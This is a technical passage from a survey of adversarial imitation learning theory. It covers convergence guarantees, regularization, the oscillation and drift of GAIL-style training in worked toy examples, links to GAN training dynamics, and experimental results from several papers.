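The policies p = q = 1 and p = q = 0 have returns of 1 and 0. Averaging their occupancy measures gives a return of 0.5. The agent can achieve this with a mixture policy, by tossing a coin before each episode to choose one of the two policies and following it to the end. Averaging the parameters instead gives p = q = 0.5 and a return of only 0.25. The policies (p = 1, q = 0) and (p = 0, q = 1) both return 0, but averaging their parameters gives a higher return of 0.25. The return is therefore neither convex nor concave in the parameters.

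The objective also need not be concave in the weights of a neural discriminator, because the discriminator's reward is a nonlinear function of those weights.

### Stationary points

For games without this structure, general optimization theory usually guarantees only a stationary point, where both players' gradients vanish. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2020) proved in *On Computation and Generalization of Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* that adversarial imitation reaches one. Their policy can be any sufficiently smooth network, but their reward is a weighted sum of fixed features, with a penalty of (μ/2)‖θ‖² on the weights θ. The penalty makes the objective strongly concave in θ, meaning that it curves downwards everywhere by at least a fixed amount. Each policy therefore has a single best reward, which changes smoothly as the policy changes.

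Each iteration takes one stochastic gradient step on the reward and one on the policy. The policy's learning rate can be at most μ/(30L + 5) times the reward's, where L measures how quickly the policy's gradient changes. With μ = 0.3, the value used in the experiments, that limit is below 6%. Within a number of iterations of order 1/ε, at least one iterate has a squared gradient below ε, but the theorem does not show which one.

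A policy can perform badly and still have a small gradient. In the two-state task, an agent with p = q = 0.01 earns 0.0001 out of a possible 1. The slope of the return with respect to either p or q is 0.01, because the agent earns nothing unless both choices are correct. At p = q = 0, the slope is zero.

### The property that rescues convergence

A result known as the performance difference lemma makes stronger theorems possible. For any reward,

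J(π_E; r) − J(π; r) = 1/(1 − γ) · Σ_s d_E(s) Σ_a [π_E(a|s) − π(a|s)] · Q(s, a)

Here d_E(s) is the share of the expert's visits that fall in state s, and Q(s, a) is the total reward the learner expects if it takes action a and then follows its own policy. If the expert earns more reward than the learner, then in some state the expert visits, the expert's choices have a higher Q than the learner's. Moving towards the expert's choices in such states improves the policy. Similarly, moving straight towards the minimum of a convex function always lowers its value. The learner's objective has a weaker property, which Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2020) call "one-point convexity" in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning with Neural Networks*, because it holds only in the direction of the expert.

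At p = q = 0 in the two-state task, with an expert who always chooses correctly, the first state contributes nothing to the sum and the second contributes the full gap of 1. The formula weights the second state by the expert's visits, whereas an ordinary policy gradient weights it by the learner's visits, which are zero here.

Zhang and colleagues use natural policy gradient, which approximately multiplies each action's probability by exp(ηQ) in every state, where η is the step size. They track the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the expert's policy to the learner's, averaged over the states the expert visits. Each update reduces this divergence by an amount proportional to η times the learner's current deficit, apart from an error of order η². The divergence starts no higher than the logarithm of the number of actions and can't fall below zero. The deficits over T updates therefore sum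 to at most order 1/η + ηT, so setting η = 1/√T makes their average at most order 1/√T.

The argument still holds even though the reward changes after every update, because the divergence between the two policies does not depend on the reward. A similar argument applies to the reward player if the objective is concave in the reward weights.

### Three global guarantees

Zhang and colleagues get that concavity from neural networks by making them extremely wide. A very wide two-layer network can learn while each weight barely moves, so it behaves almost like a linear function of its weights near their random starting values. Their 1/√T rate needs a width of order T⁶, which for T = 100 is a trillion hidden units, before constants. They also assume that the environment's dynamics have a nearly linear form and that the learner remains likely enough to visit the states the expert visits. The regularizer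 leaves a bias proportional to λ that further training does not remove.

Guan, Xu and Liang (2020), in *When Will Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning Algorithms Attain Global Convergence*, drop the restrictions on width and dynamics. They require only that the objective be strongly concave in the reward's parameters, which a suitable regularizer can ensure. However, their algorithm almost solves the reward problem before every policy step, using a number of reward steps that grows as log(1/ε).

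The convergence proofs cover four policy updates: projected gradient, Frank-Wolfe, natural gradient and a version of TRPO. The first three converge at a rate of 1/√T over T iterations and need on the order of 1/ε⁴ samples to reach an error of ε. TRPO needs on the order of 1/ε³ samples, or 1/ε² with an entropy bonus, which also improves its rate to about 1/T. With a policy network, natural gradient also leaves an error that depends on how well the network can represent the advantages of different actions.

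For projected gradient and Frank-Wolfe, the key is gradient dominance. A function f has this property if, for some constant C,

f(θ) − f(θ*) ≤ C · max over θ' of ⟨θ − θ', ∇f(θ)⟩

where θ* is the optimum. When no direction offers an improvement, the right side is zero, so the policy is already optimal. The two-state task shows that this depends on which states the learner reaches. If the reward class can reward only the final action, no finite C works at p = q = 0. A more flexible reward removes this trap, because it also favours the expert's first action, which the learner never takes.

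The oldest of the three guarantees is the narrowest but in one respect the strongest. *On the Global Convergence of Imitation Learning* (Cai, Hong and colleagues, 2019) studies linear quadratic regulators, where the next state is linear in the current state and action, the cost is quadratic, and the policy multiplies the state by a matrix. The cost is not convex in that matrix but is gradient-dominated. With exact gradients and one step per player, both the policy and the cost function converge to a unique saddle point. Once they are close enough, a measure of the remaining error shrinks by at least a constant factor at each iteration.

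The main difficulty is that a bad policy can make the system unstable, so that its state grows without limit and its cost becomes infinite. Cai and colleagues avoid this by keeping the cost player's learning rate small relative to the policy's. Convergence also requires the policy's learning rate to be small relative to the cost player's. Both requirements can be met only under an additional condition, which in their example means allowing only cost matrices above a sufficiently high minimum.

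### A bound with an optimization term

These theorems mostly treat optimization separately from the number of demonstrations. Chen and colleagues combine the two in a separate result. They show that if the learner's policy is within ε of the best achievable fit to the demonstrations, its true imitation gap exceeds the best achievable gap by at most ε plus a statistical error that falls as 1/√n with n demonstrations. However, they take ε as given rather than deriving it from the training algorithm.

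Li, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning*, bound all the parts together for an algorithm called MB-AIL. In each of K rounds, it runs one episode, updates the reward, and fits a set of plausible models of the environment. It then adopts the policy that earns the most in the most favourable of these models. Apart from constants, logarithms and terms that shrink faster, the imitation gap is at most

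√(σ_E² log|R| / N) + √(σ² (d log|P| + log|R|) / K) + 1/√K

N is the number of demonstrations, |R| and |P| are the sizes of the reward and model classes, and d measures how hard the environment is to explore. σ_E² is the variance of the expert's return, and σ² is the largest such variance for any policy. The last term is the reward player's optimization error.

In a deterministic environment with deterministic policies, both variances are zero. The remaining statistical terms fall as 1/N and 1/K, so the slowest term is the optimization error, which falls as 1/√K. After 10,000 episodes, 1/√K is 0.01 and 1/K is 0.0001. Li and colleagues note that a faster rate is possible in this case only if one ignores the optimization error.

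Their optimization error measures regret, meaning how much better the best single reward would have separated the expert from the learner over all K rounds than the learned rewards did. It doesn't measure the distance between the learned reward and the exact solution, so it can be low even if the reward never stops changing. The analysis has no corresponding term for the policy because it assumes that the planner finds the best policy exactly.

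Li and colleagues also prove that any imitation method needs at least the order of σ_E²/ε² demonstrations in the worst case. Their lower bound on online episodes also grows as 1/ε², but shrinks exponentially with the number of demonstrations. Slow progress in a random environment may therefore come from too little data, even if the optimizer works perfectly.

### How regularization gives a faster rate

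Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Benefits of Regularization*, obtain a bound of order 1/K + 1/N, ignoring logarithms, by regularizing both players. The policy pays τ times its Kullback-Leibler divergence from a fixed reference policy. With a uniform reference, this is equivalent to an entropy bonus. The reward pays a penalty of

(α/2) · (ω E_expert[r²] + (1 − ω) E_π[r²])

summed over the steps of an episode, where ω lies between 0 and 1 and divides the weight between expert and learner data.

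On the reward side, the improvement comes from a trade-off between noise and curvature. With N demonstrations, sampling noise can distort the comparison of two rewards by about σx/√N, where x is the distance between them. Without a penalty, choosing the wrong reward can cost that much. A penalty with curvature c subtracts cx², and

σx/√N − cx² ≤ σ²/(4cN)

for every x. With σ = c = 1 and N = 100, the cost of an error one unit away would have been 0.1, but now no error can cost more than 0.0025. The same reasoning turns noise in the learner's episodes into a cost of order 1/K.

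The divergence penalty makes the policy change smoothly with its value estimates. Suppose two actions are equally likely under the correct estimates and the estimated difference between their values is off by δ. The regularized policy loses only about δ²/(8τ), which is 0.00125 for δ = 0.1 and τ = 1. A policy that always takes the apparently better action can lose the full 0.1. Zhou and colleagues add a bonus to uncertain value estimates to encourage exploration, and their planning error depends on the squares of these bonuses.

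The faster rate applies to the regularized saddle-point gap, which is the total amount that the two players could still gain in the regularized game. Zhou and colleagues caution that this rate does not carry over to the ordinary imitation gap. They cite lower bounds by Foster and colleagues (2024) showing that, for general policy classes, imitating a stochastic expert can require on the order of 1/ε² demonstrations under that criterion.

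The one-state example, in which the expert takes action 1 with probability 0.7, shows the bias that the reward penalty introduces. With τ = 1 and a uniform reference, a game without the penalty recovers the correct difference of 0.847 between the two actions' rewards. With α = 1 and ω = 1/2, the difference at the exact saddle point is 0.43, and the learner takes action 1 with probability 0.60. More data or a better optimizer would bring training closer to these biased values. Reducing α to 0.1 raises the difference to 0.78 and the probability to 0.68, but it also increases a factor in the reward part of the bound from 4.5 to 22. If α and τ shrink as 1/√K to remove the bias, the bound returns to roughly the usual 1/√K.

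### Averages and last iterates

Users normally keep the last policy network, but most of the theorems concern something else:

| Theorem | What it covers | Quantity it controls | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cai and colleagues | Last policy and last cost | Distance to the regularized saddle point | Geometric, eventually |
| Chen and colleagues | Best iterate | Squared gradient | 1/T |
| Zhang and colleagues | Mixture of all policies | Imitation gap | 1/√T, plus bias |
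| Guan and colleagues | Average over single policies | Regularized imitation gap | 1/√T, or about 1/T with entropy |
| Li and colleagues | Mixture of all policies | Imitation gap | 1/√K + 1/√N |
| Zhou and colleagues | Mixture of policies and averaged reward | Regularized saddle-point gap | 1/K + 1/N |

A mixture of policies can match the expert even when every policy in it is poor. Suppose the expert takes action 1 half the time, while training alternates between a policy that always takes it and one that never does. The mixture's occupancy measure matches the expert's exactly, so its imitation gap is zero. But if rewards range from −1 to 1, each policy alone has a gap of 1 for a single decision. The guarantees for MB-AIL and for Zhang and colleagues' algorithm therefore do not rule out training that oscillates indefinitely.

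Guan and colleagues' guarantee is stronger in this respect because they find the worst reward for each policy before averaging, so errors in opposite directions can't cancel. If the average is small, a policy drawn at random from the training run is good in expectation, although the last one may not be.

Regularizing the policy also limits oscillation. The definitions in Zhou and colleagues' game imply that the average divergence of the individual policies from the saddle-point policy, weighted by the states they visit, is at most the saddle-point gap divided by τ. Each of the alternating learner's policies has a divergence of log 2, or about 0.69, from the even policy, so the learner would violate this limit once the gap fell below 0.69τ.

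### What the guarantees leave open about the reward

Without a regularizer, the game has the same non-identifiability as ordinary IRL, because any reward in the class for which the expert is optimal can be part of a saddle point.

A strongly convex regularizer ψ makes the reward unique, but once the learner's policy matches the expert's, that reward does not depend on what the expert did. The objective reduces to −λψ(r), so the best reward is the one ψ penalizes least. If ψ penalizes the size of the reward, for example, the best reward is zero everywhere. So in the games of Zhang and colleagues and Guan and colleagues, the policy can converge to the expert's while the reward ends up with no information about the expert's goals.

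Cai and colleagues rule out a zero cost by requiring positive cost matrices. They show that the saddle-point policy equals the expert's when there is no regularizer, but their convergence proof requires one. With the regularizer, the two policies match only if the expert is optimal for the cost that minimizes the regularizer. The algorithm provably converges in both policy and cost, but generally not to the expert's policy or cost.

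The game with a regularized policy is more informative, because the learner needs a nonzero reward to move away from the reference policy. A small saddle-point gap also keeps the averaged reward close to the saddle-point reward. Because of the penalty's curvature, the squared distance between the two rewards, averaged over the states and actions that the expert and the saddle-point policy visit, is at most 2/α times the gap. For α = 1 and a gap of 0.01, the root-mean-square error is at most 0.14. Huang and Jiang's bound has the same square-root relationship. This error is measured from the regularized solution, however, so it doesn't include the shrinkage from 0.847 to 0.43.

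Chen and colleagues note that with a small reward class, a small imitation gap doesn't imply similar policies. In the two-state task, a class that rewards only the final correct action can't distinguish an expert with p = 0.5 and q = 1 from a learner with p = 1 and q = 0.5. Enlarging the class would separate them but would also require more demonstrations.

### How far the assumptions are from practice

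Ordinary training uses a different objective from these algorithms. GAIL's classification loss comes from a ψ whose slope becomes infinite as D approaches 0, so Zhang and colleagues' assumption of a bounded slope holds only if the discriminator's output is limited. None of the six theorems covers AIRL's discriminator, which includes the policy's own probabilities.

GAIL alternates single reward and policy steps, whereas Guan and colleagues almost solve for the reward before each policy step. Zhang and colleagues take only one reward step, but at each iteration they estimate the policy's values with a number of updates that grows with the network's width.

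Replay buffers, which store data from earlier policies, have some theoretical support. The four proofs from 2019 and 2020 cover algorithms that update the discriminator with the current policy's behaviour, but the reward update that Li and colleagues suggest for MB-AIL, follow-the-regularized-leader, uses every past episode. In effect, it finds the reward that best separates the expert from all previous learners together. AIRL's buffer applies the same idea to 20 iterations. Li and colleagues also cite a 2024 convergence guarantee for adversarial imitation with off-policy data in small, tabular environments.

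Adam, a common optimizer for neural networks, scales each weight's step by running averages of its past gradients. The six analyses instead use plain, projected or natural gradients, mirror descent, or exact planning. Several also require a fixed ratio between the players' step sizes. Adam changes its effective step sizes throughout training, so choosing the right initial learning rates does not guarantee that this ratio holds.

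The available experiments test only parts of the theory. Li and colleagues trained a neural-network version of MB-AIL on three simulated robots with 64 demonstrations each. On Humanoid, the most complex of the three, it scored 5,816 over three seeds, compared with 1,614 for GAIL and 5,885 for the expert. This version differs from GAIL in both its learned model and its training procedure, so the result does not isolate the effect of better optimization.

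Chen and colleagues came closer to testing a single assumption of their theorem, that only the last layer of the reward network is trained. On Acrobot, MountainCar and Hopper, with 500 demonstrations per task, they compared training only the last layer with training every layer. When only the last layer was trained, taking ten reward steps per iteration instead of one made little difference. Training every layer gave slightly higher scores over five runs, but it was less stable and took longer to converge.

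## Small dynamical models of oscillation and drift

Most of the convergence theorems do not cover the last iterate. A problem with one state and two actions is small enough that one can follow every update. The iterates may circle the solution indefinitely or settle at a point where the policy differs from the expert's, and these outcomes have different causes and remedies.

### The one-state example in motion

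The expert again takes action 1 with probability 0.7. (All calculations with this example are the author's own.) The learner takes it with probability p, and w is the reward for action 1, with the reward for action 2 fixed at 0. Without entropy, the learner minimizes w(0.7 − p) and the reward player maximizes it. If both take a gradient step at the same time with learning rate η, the updates are

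p ← p + ηw

w ← w + η(0.7 − p)

The only saddle point is p = 0.7 and w = 0. While the learner takes action 1 too rarely, w rises, and a positive w raises p. But w is still positive when p reaches 0.7, so p overshoots. Then w starts to fall, but it turns negative only after p is well past 0.7.

The two variables rotate around the saddle point, and their distance from it, √((p − 0.7)² + w²), grows by a factor of √(1 + η²) at every step. With η = 0.1, the distance is 1.64 times as large after 100 steps. A run that starts at p = 0.6 and w = 0 goes through these values:

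| Step | p | w |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.600 | 0.000 |
| 16 | 0.703 | 0.108 |
| 32 | 0.817 | −0.006 |
| 47 | 0.704 | −0.126 |
| 63 | 0.563 | −0.001 |
| 100 | 0.841 | −0.085 |

At steps 16 and 47 the policy almost exactly matches the expert's, but the rewards have opposite signs. Someone who stopped at step 16 would conclude that the expert prefers action 1, the opposite of what they would conclude at step 47. At step 32 the reward is nearly correct for this game, but the policy is close to its worst.

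GAIL updates its two networks in turn. If the model does the same, so that w responds to the new value of p instead of the old one, the distance stops growing and stays between 0.098 and 0.103. Averaging removes most of the rotation. Over the first 63 simultaneous steps, about one full turn, the average p is 0.700 and the average w is −0.006. That average is close to the exact solution, but the reward there is 0, which contains no information about the expert.

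### Entropy as friction

An entropy bonus changes both the solution and the path to it. Describe the policy by its logit θ = log(p / (1 − p)), so that p = σ(θ) = 1 / (1 + e^(−θ)). With very small steps and an entropy weight of 1, the updates become

dθ/dt = a(w − θ)

dw/dt = b(0.7 − σ(θ))

where a is the policy's learning rate and b the reward's. Both rates of change are zero only at θ = w = 0.847, the exact maximum-entropy reward.

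Combining the two equations gives

d²θ/dt² = −a · dθ/dt − ab(σ(θ) − 0.7)

This is the equation of a ball rolling in a bowl with friction. The height of the bowl is ab times the loss of maximum-entropy IRL. The friction term, −a · dθ/dt, comes entirely from the entropy bonus. It always brings the ball, which would otherwise roll back and forth forever, to rest at the bottom.

Small deviations from the solution change as e^(zt), where z² + az + 0.21ab = 0 and 0.21 is the slope of σ at the solution. The real part of z is always negative, so the solution is stable. When b exceeds about 1.19a, however, z is complex and the policy overshoots. If the policy and the reward start with the same small error, the policy's logit swings past the solution by 32% of that error when b = 10a, and by 71% when b = 100a.

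Raising b beyond 1.19a doesn't speed up convergence, because deviations still shrink at a rate of a/2. A much slower reward avoids overshooting but takes longer to settle. At b = 0.1a, deviations eventually shrink about 23 times more slowly than at the threshold.

Lowering the entropy weight λ weakens the friction. Overshooting begins at b = 1.19λ²a, and deviations shrink at a rate of only λa/2. When the system overshoots, simultaneous updates are stable only if the reward's learning rate per step is below 4.76λ. For λ = 0.001, the weight that improved Ho and Ermon's results on one task, this limit is 0.0048. The limit doesn't apply directly to GAIL's classification loss, which has friction of its own.

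### Which player should learn faster

The threshold in this model is easier to meet when the policy updates quickly and the reward updates slowly. Ordinary maximum-entropy IRL is the extreme case, since it solves for the policy completely before every reward step. But updating the policy faster than the reward helps only because the friction in this model acts on the policy.

In GAIL, the classification loss damps the discriminator by pulling D back when it moves away from the ratio that the data support. In the one-state example with λ = 0 and a separate output for each action, GAIL is locally stable at any pair of learning rates. It still oscillates as it converges if the policy's learning rate is more than about 8.5% of the discriminator's, so the discriminator should be faster here. Chen and colleagues' convergence theorem similarly assumes a penalty on the reward weights and a policy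 that learns more slowly than the reward. In general, the damped player should learn fast enough to stay near its best response as the other player changes. If neither player is damped, no ratio of learning rates stops the rotation.

*Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies adversarial training to the reasoning of language models. It takes several discriminator steps per policy update, on the grounds that an undertrained discriminator gives a noisy reward.

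The reward mapping, which turns D into the policy's reward, also affects how fast the policy changes. Near D = 1/2, a small change in the discriminator's log-odds changes AIRL's reward, log D − log(1 − D), twice as much as GAIL's, −log(1 − D). *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025) studies this mapping and reports that most attempts to stabilize training have focused on the discriminator instead.

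AIRL's discriminator behaves differently because it contains the policy's own probabilities. In the one-state problem, the gradient for each action is

df(a)/dt = b · π(a) · (π_E(a) − exp f(a)) / (π(a) + exp f(a))

f(a) rises when exp f(a) is below the expert's probability of a and falls when it is above. So f moves towards log π_E without reversing direction, whatever the policy does. The policy affects only the speed, which is zero for an action that the learner never takes.

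With several states, the target also includes the mismatch in state visits between the expert and the policy, log(d_E(s)/d_π(s)), so the reward's target again changes as the policy changes. With exact gradients and small steps, any oscillation in AIRL's f must therefore come from this mismatch.

### The same rotation in games and image generators

Rotation of this kind is common in zero-sum games. *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning* (Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2017) studied Follow the Regularized Leader, a family of learning rules that includes gradient descent and multiplicative weights. Under these rules, each player chooses the strategy that maximizes its total past payoff minus a regularization term.

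"Cycles in Adversarial Regularized Learning" proves that in continuous time, if the game has an equilibrium in which both players play every option with positive probability, almost every path returns arbitrarily close to its starting point infinitely often. This holds for any regularizer. Each player's average regret still falls as 1/t, so the players can cycle forever even as regret, which Li and colleagues use to measure optimization error, approaches zero.

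The regularizer in these rules controls how sharply a player responds to past payoffs. An entropy bonus changes the payoffs themselves, which damps the oscillation. TRPO's limit on the size of each policy step is more like the regularizer than the bonus, so by itself it probably slows a cycle without ending it.

Mertikopoulos and colleagues also found that convergence is possible only if the game has a unique pure equilibrium. The one-state rotation likewise depends on the expert's randomness. If the expert always took action 1, w could never fall, since 1 − p is never negative. A run that started at w = 0 would stop at p = 1 with whatever positive reward it had reached.

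Research on GANs arrived at similar results using eigenvalues, which describe how small deviations from a solution change. An eigenvalue's real part determines whether the deviations shrink, and its imaginary part determines how fast they rotate. *The Numerics of GANs* (2017) found that simultaneous gradient steps can fail either because the real part is zero or because the imaginary part is so large that only extremely small steps converge.

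The same year, Nagarajan and Kolter proved that GAN training is locally stable if the real and generated data both have smooth densities. Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin (2018) then showed in *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?* that this condition is necessary, using a counterexample called the Dirac-GAN. In this example, all the real data sit at 0, the generator puts all its data at a point θ, and the discriminator gives a point x the score ψx. The objective is f(ψθ) + f(0), where f depends on the choice of loss. With f(t) = t, the Dirac-GAN is the one-state game without entropy, apart from a sign.

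In continuous time, the squared distance from the solution, θ² + ψ², stays constant. With simultaneous steps of size h, the distance grows at every step, by a factor of √(1 + h² f′(0)²) near the solution. Alternating steps produced stable cycles in experiments by Mescheder and colleagues. If each round has n_g generator steps and n_d discriminator steps, the eigenvalues lie on the boundary of stability when √(n_g n_d) · h · f′(0) is at most 2, and at least one lies outside it when the value is larger. Taking more discriminator steps therefore doesn't make training converge, and using separate learning rates didn't either in their experiments.

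The Dirac-GAN's discriminator is undamped because, once θ = 0, the two data sets coincide at a single point, where every slope ψ gives the same score. In the one-state GAIL example, both actions occur in both data sets, so the classification loss corrects the output for each. Imitation learning on simulated robots may be closer to the Dirac-GAN, because a deterministic expert takes only one action in each state. Its data cover a thin slice of the possible state-action pairs, and nothing determines the discriminator's slope in directions that lead off that slice.

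Mescheder and colleagues restored convergence by adding noise to the data or penalizing the discriminator's slope. With a penalty of (γ/2)ψ², the eigenvalues are

−γ/2 ± √(γ²/4 − f′(0)²)

The real part of the eigenvalues is negative for any positive γ, and the rotation disappears at γ = 2|f′(0)|, which is 1 for the usual logistic loss. Local convergence was also proved for general GANs with a similar penalty on either the real or the generated data. WGAN-GP, a popular alternative that pulls the size of the discriminator's slope towards 1 instead of 0, did not converge on the Dirac-GAN. *Towards a Better Understanding and Regularization of GAN Training Dynamics* (2018) found that in a simple GAN, regularizing only the generator gives exactly the same eigenvalues as regularizing only the discriminator.

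The choice matters more when the goal is to recover a reward. People who generate images discard the discriminator after training, so they lose nothing if a penalty flattens it. In inverse reinforcement learning, the discriminator contains the recovered reward. Subtracting 0.05w² from the reward player's objective in the one-state game with entropy adds damping, but it also moves the exact solution for w from 0.847 to 0.58 and the learner's probability from 0.70 to 0.64.

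### C-GAIL's theorem about drift

Luo, Pearce and colleagues (2024), in *C-GAIL*, applied this type of analysis to GAIL. They let every value of D and every action probability follow its own gradient in continuous time. Their text describes D as the expert's probability, but their objective makes it the learner's, so the equations here replace their D with 1 − D:

dD(s, a)/dt = ρ_E(s, a) / D(s, a) − ρ_π(s, a) / (1 − D(s, a))

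dπ(a|s)/dt = ρ_π(s) · A(s, a)

Here ρ_π(s) is the discounted frequency with which the policy visits state s, and A is the advantage under the reward −log(1 − D) − λ log π.

The desired outcome is D = 1/2 everywhere and π = π_E. At that point the first equation gives zero, but according to the theorem the second does not if λ is positive, so a learner that starts exactly there drifts away. Luo and colleagues conclude that GAIL cannot converge to the expert's policy even with unlimited data and model capacity.

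This conclusion is correct for almost every expert, but the proof contains a mistake. When D = 1/2, the discriminator rewards every action equally and only the entropy bonus distinguishes them. The policy therefore drifts towards more randomness unless the expert is already as random as possible. The proof mistakenly averages over an action when computing that action's value, which leaves only differences in future entropy. In the one-state problem the future is the same after either action, so the proof's formula gives no drift. The correct calculation gives action 1 an advantage 0.847λ lower than action 2's, which pushes p from 0.7 towards 0.5.

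This kind of drift settles at a different equilibrium of the regularized objective, where the discriminator's reward balances the entropy bonus, so it is not cycling. In the one-state problem, this equilibrium is at p = 0.669 for λ = 0.1, with D = 0.511 for action 1 and 0.476 for action 2, and at p = 0.568 for λ = 1. With λ = 0.1, a learner that starts at the expert's policy changes p by about 0.03 and then stops. It stops at the exact solution of GAIL's objective, so the drift is not optimization error.

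The two problems also respond differently to changes in training. Smaller steps or averaging can reduce the effect of a cycle, but neither moves a biased equilibrium. Lowering λ brings that equilibrium closer to the expert but also reduces the damping on the policy. At λ = 0.001 the bias in p is only about 0.0004, and Luo and colleagues' corollary shows that the desired outcome is an equilibrium at λ = 0. Ho and Ermon used a positive λ only on Reacher, a simulated arm, so the theorem applies to only one of their tasks.

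Entropy doesn't always cause this bias. In the one-state game with entropy, nothing regularizes the reward, so w can rise to 0.847 and keep the policy at 0.7. In GAIL, the discriminator can favour an action only while the learner takes it less often than the expert does, so some mismatch must remain to balance the entropy bonus.

### The one-step controller

To remove the drift, Luo and colleagues turned to control theory, which adds terms to a system's equations to steer it to a chosen state. They simplified the problem to a single decision in a state that occurs with probability c:

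dD/dt = c · π_E / D − c · π / (1 − D)

dπ/dt = −c [log(1 − D) + λ log π + λ]

Each action now has its own pair of equations, but they do not keep the action probabilities summing to one. At D = 1/2 and λ = 0, every action's probability rises at the rate c log 2, so with two actions the sum rises at 1.39c. The expert's policy is then not an equilibrium even without entropy, which contradicts the corollary for the full problem. Subtracting the average rate over all actions would keep the sum constant but make the actions depend on each other again.

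The controller adds −k(D − 1/2) to the first equation. To the second it adds

cλ log π_E + c log(1/2) + cλ + α(π/π_E − 1)

At the desired outcome, the first three terms cancel the original rate of change. One of them, c log(1/2), removes the artefact of the missing constraint, and the other two remove the effect of entropy. The controller therefore needs the expert's action probabilities, which the learner is trying to find.

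Luo and colleagues prove that the controlled system is asymptotically stable, meaning that it converges if it starts close enough to the desired outcome. Their proof has a sign error in a determinant, where −4c² should be +4c². The theorem still holds because the error only makes its conditions stricter than necessary. With the correct sign, k > 0 and α < cλ are sufficient.

In the corrected calculation, the linearized system is stable even with k, α and λ all zero, as long as the constant term stays in place. But deviations are only weakly damped for actions that the expert rarely takes. For an action with probability 0.01 and c = 1, they shrink at a rate of 0.04 while rotating at a rate of about 2. Setting k = 1 raises the damping rate to 0.54.

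### The practical regularizer and its results

The practical algorithm uses only the discriminator's half of the controller. It subtracts (k/2)(D − 1/2)² from the discriminator's objective, averaged over both expert and learner data. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that this version has no convergence guarantee, even in the one-step setting.

The drift in their theorem comes from the policy's equation, which this algorithm leaves unchanged. If λ is positive, the penalty slightly increases the bias because it weakens the signal that opposes the entropy term. In the one-state problem with λ = 0.1, the equilibrium moves from 0.669 to 0.663 with k = 1 and to 0.62 with k = 10. Without the entropy term, the equilibrium stays at 0.7 and the penalty only adds damping.

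The main experiments used five robots from the MuJoCo physics simulator, with four demonstrations and five random seeds each. The baseline was GAIL-DAC, a variant from *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) that reuses data from earlier policies. The table gives final returns with standard deviations and the millions of training iterations needed to reach 95% of the return.

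| Task | Return, baseline | Return, with penalty | Iterations, baseline | Iterations, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-Cheetah | 5,098 ± 63 | 5,102 ± 6 | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| Hopper | 3,521 ± 37 | 3,586 ± 9 | 0.51 | 0.06 |
| Reacher | −10.6 ± 5.6 | −8.6 ± 1.5 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Ant | 3,268 ± 1,301 | 4,239 ± 43 | 0.92 | 0.34 |
| Walker2D | 4,559 ± 303 | 5,913 ± 147 | 0.43 | 0.41 |

The standard deviation fell on every task, by a factor of about 30 on Ant and 2 on Walker2D. The speed-ups range from 5% on Walker2D to a factor of 8.5 on Hopper, although the paper's text gives a factor of 5 for Hopper. Luo and colleagues also report that the range of the return's oscillations was about ten times smaller on Ant and more than three times smaller on Walker2D. Towards the end of training, the distance between the learner's and the expert's state distributions was less than half the baseline's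 on all five tasks.

Entropy drift is unlikely to explain the baseline's oscillation, because Kostrikov and colleagues trained the policy with TD3, which learns a deterministic policy and has no entropy bonus. Added friction is a more plausible reason for the improvement. The baseline already had a gradient penalty, but it was the WGAN-GP type, which failed to stabilize the Dirac-GAN. The baseline also halved the policy's learning rate every 100,000 steps, so part of any late flattening in either version's curves comes from that schedule.

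With the original GAIL, the penalty raised the return on Ant from 2,087 to 2,411, compared with 2,408 for the expert. Values of k from 0.1 to 10 all reduced oscillation. In a diffusion-based variant, the penalty lowered the return on Ant from 5,143 to 4,207, which was closer to the expert's 4,228. Results on five Atari games over ten runs were mixed. The score on Hero rose from 13,943 to 23,913, but the score on Seaquest fell from 1,474 to 1,389.

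These experiments don't show how much of the improvement comes from friction. Some of it may come from lower statistical error, because a discriminator that stays close to 1/2 also has less freedom to memorize four demonstrations. The experiments also don't show whether a more stable run recovers a better reward, because AIRL appears only as a baseline without the penalty, and Luo and colleagues did not train new policies on their final discriminators.

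### Noise and neural networks

All the equations above use exact gradients. In practice, the reward player sees only a sample of the learner's actions, and with a fixed learning rate this noise keeps the reward moving even if the solution is stable. In the one-state game with an entropy weight of 1, suppose that each reward step has learning rate β and uses n sampled actions. The variance of w around the solution is then roughly

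(β / 2n) · (1 + 0.21 b/a)

With β = 0.1 and n = 20, the standard deviation is 0.055 if b = a and 0.23 if b = 100a. Different seeds would end with visibly different rewards even though no run cycles persistently or has a biased equilibrium.

*Noise-conditioned Energy-based Annealed Rewards (NEAR)* (2025) found that some of this variation remains without the two-player dynamics. When the policy was paused and the discriminator kept training in adversarial motion priors, a GAIL-like method for imitating movement, the rewards still had high variance. Rotation between the players cannot explain that variance, because in the noise-free GAIL model a discriminator facing a fixed policy moves steadily to its best response.

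Deterministic policies can also make gradients explode. In *Exploring Gradient Explosion in Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Wang et al. (2024) argue that this is inevitable in GAIL with such policies, because the learner occasionally differs greatly from the expert. Stochastic policies and reward clipping both avoid the problem. Linearized equations describe only small deviations from the solution, so they cannot show this failure, which is neither a cycle nor a biased equilibrium.

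The discriminator's loss can also be stable when the policy is poor. In *KlaskTron-IL* (2026), a benchmark based on the tabletop game Klask, GAIL's discriminator had a loss of around 0.68, close to log 2 ≈ 0.69 at D = 1/2, and an accuracy of 55–60%, yet the agent played badly. The discriminator had learned that experts stay close to the ball, but its input covered only one moment at a time. A cycle can also combine a near-chance discriminator with a poor policy. At step 32 of the one-state run, w was almost zero while the policy was far from the expert's. The loss alone cannot distinguish a cycle from a discriminator with too limited an input.

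The score curve has a similar limitation, because a late decline could come from rotation, a biased equilibrium, noise, or a discriminator that perfectly separates the expert's data from the learner's. *Coupled Distributional Random Expert Distillation for World Model Online Imitation Learning* (2025) reports that an adversarial method called IQ-MPC failed to maintain expert-level performance during extended training on some tasks, and that an overly powerful discriminator led to suboptimal policies on others. The one-state example can't reproduce perfect separation, because both actions appear in both data sets. With continuous states and actions, the two samples may have no state-action pair in common, and a large enough network can then tell them apart even if the underlying policies are identical.

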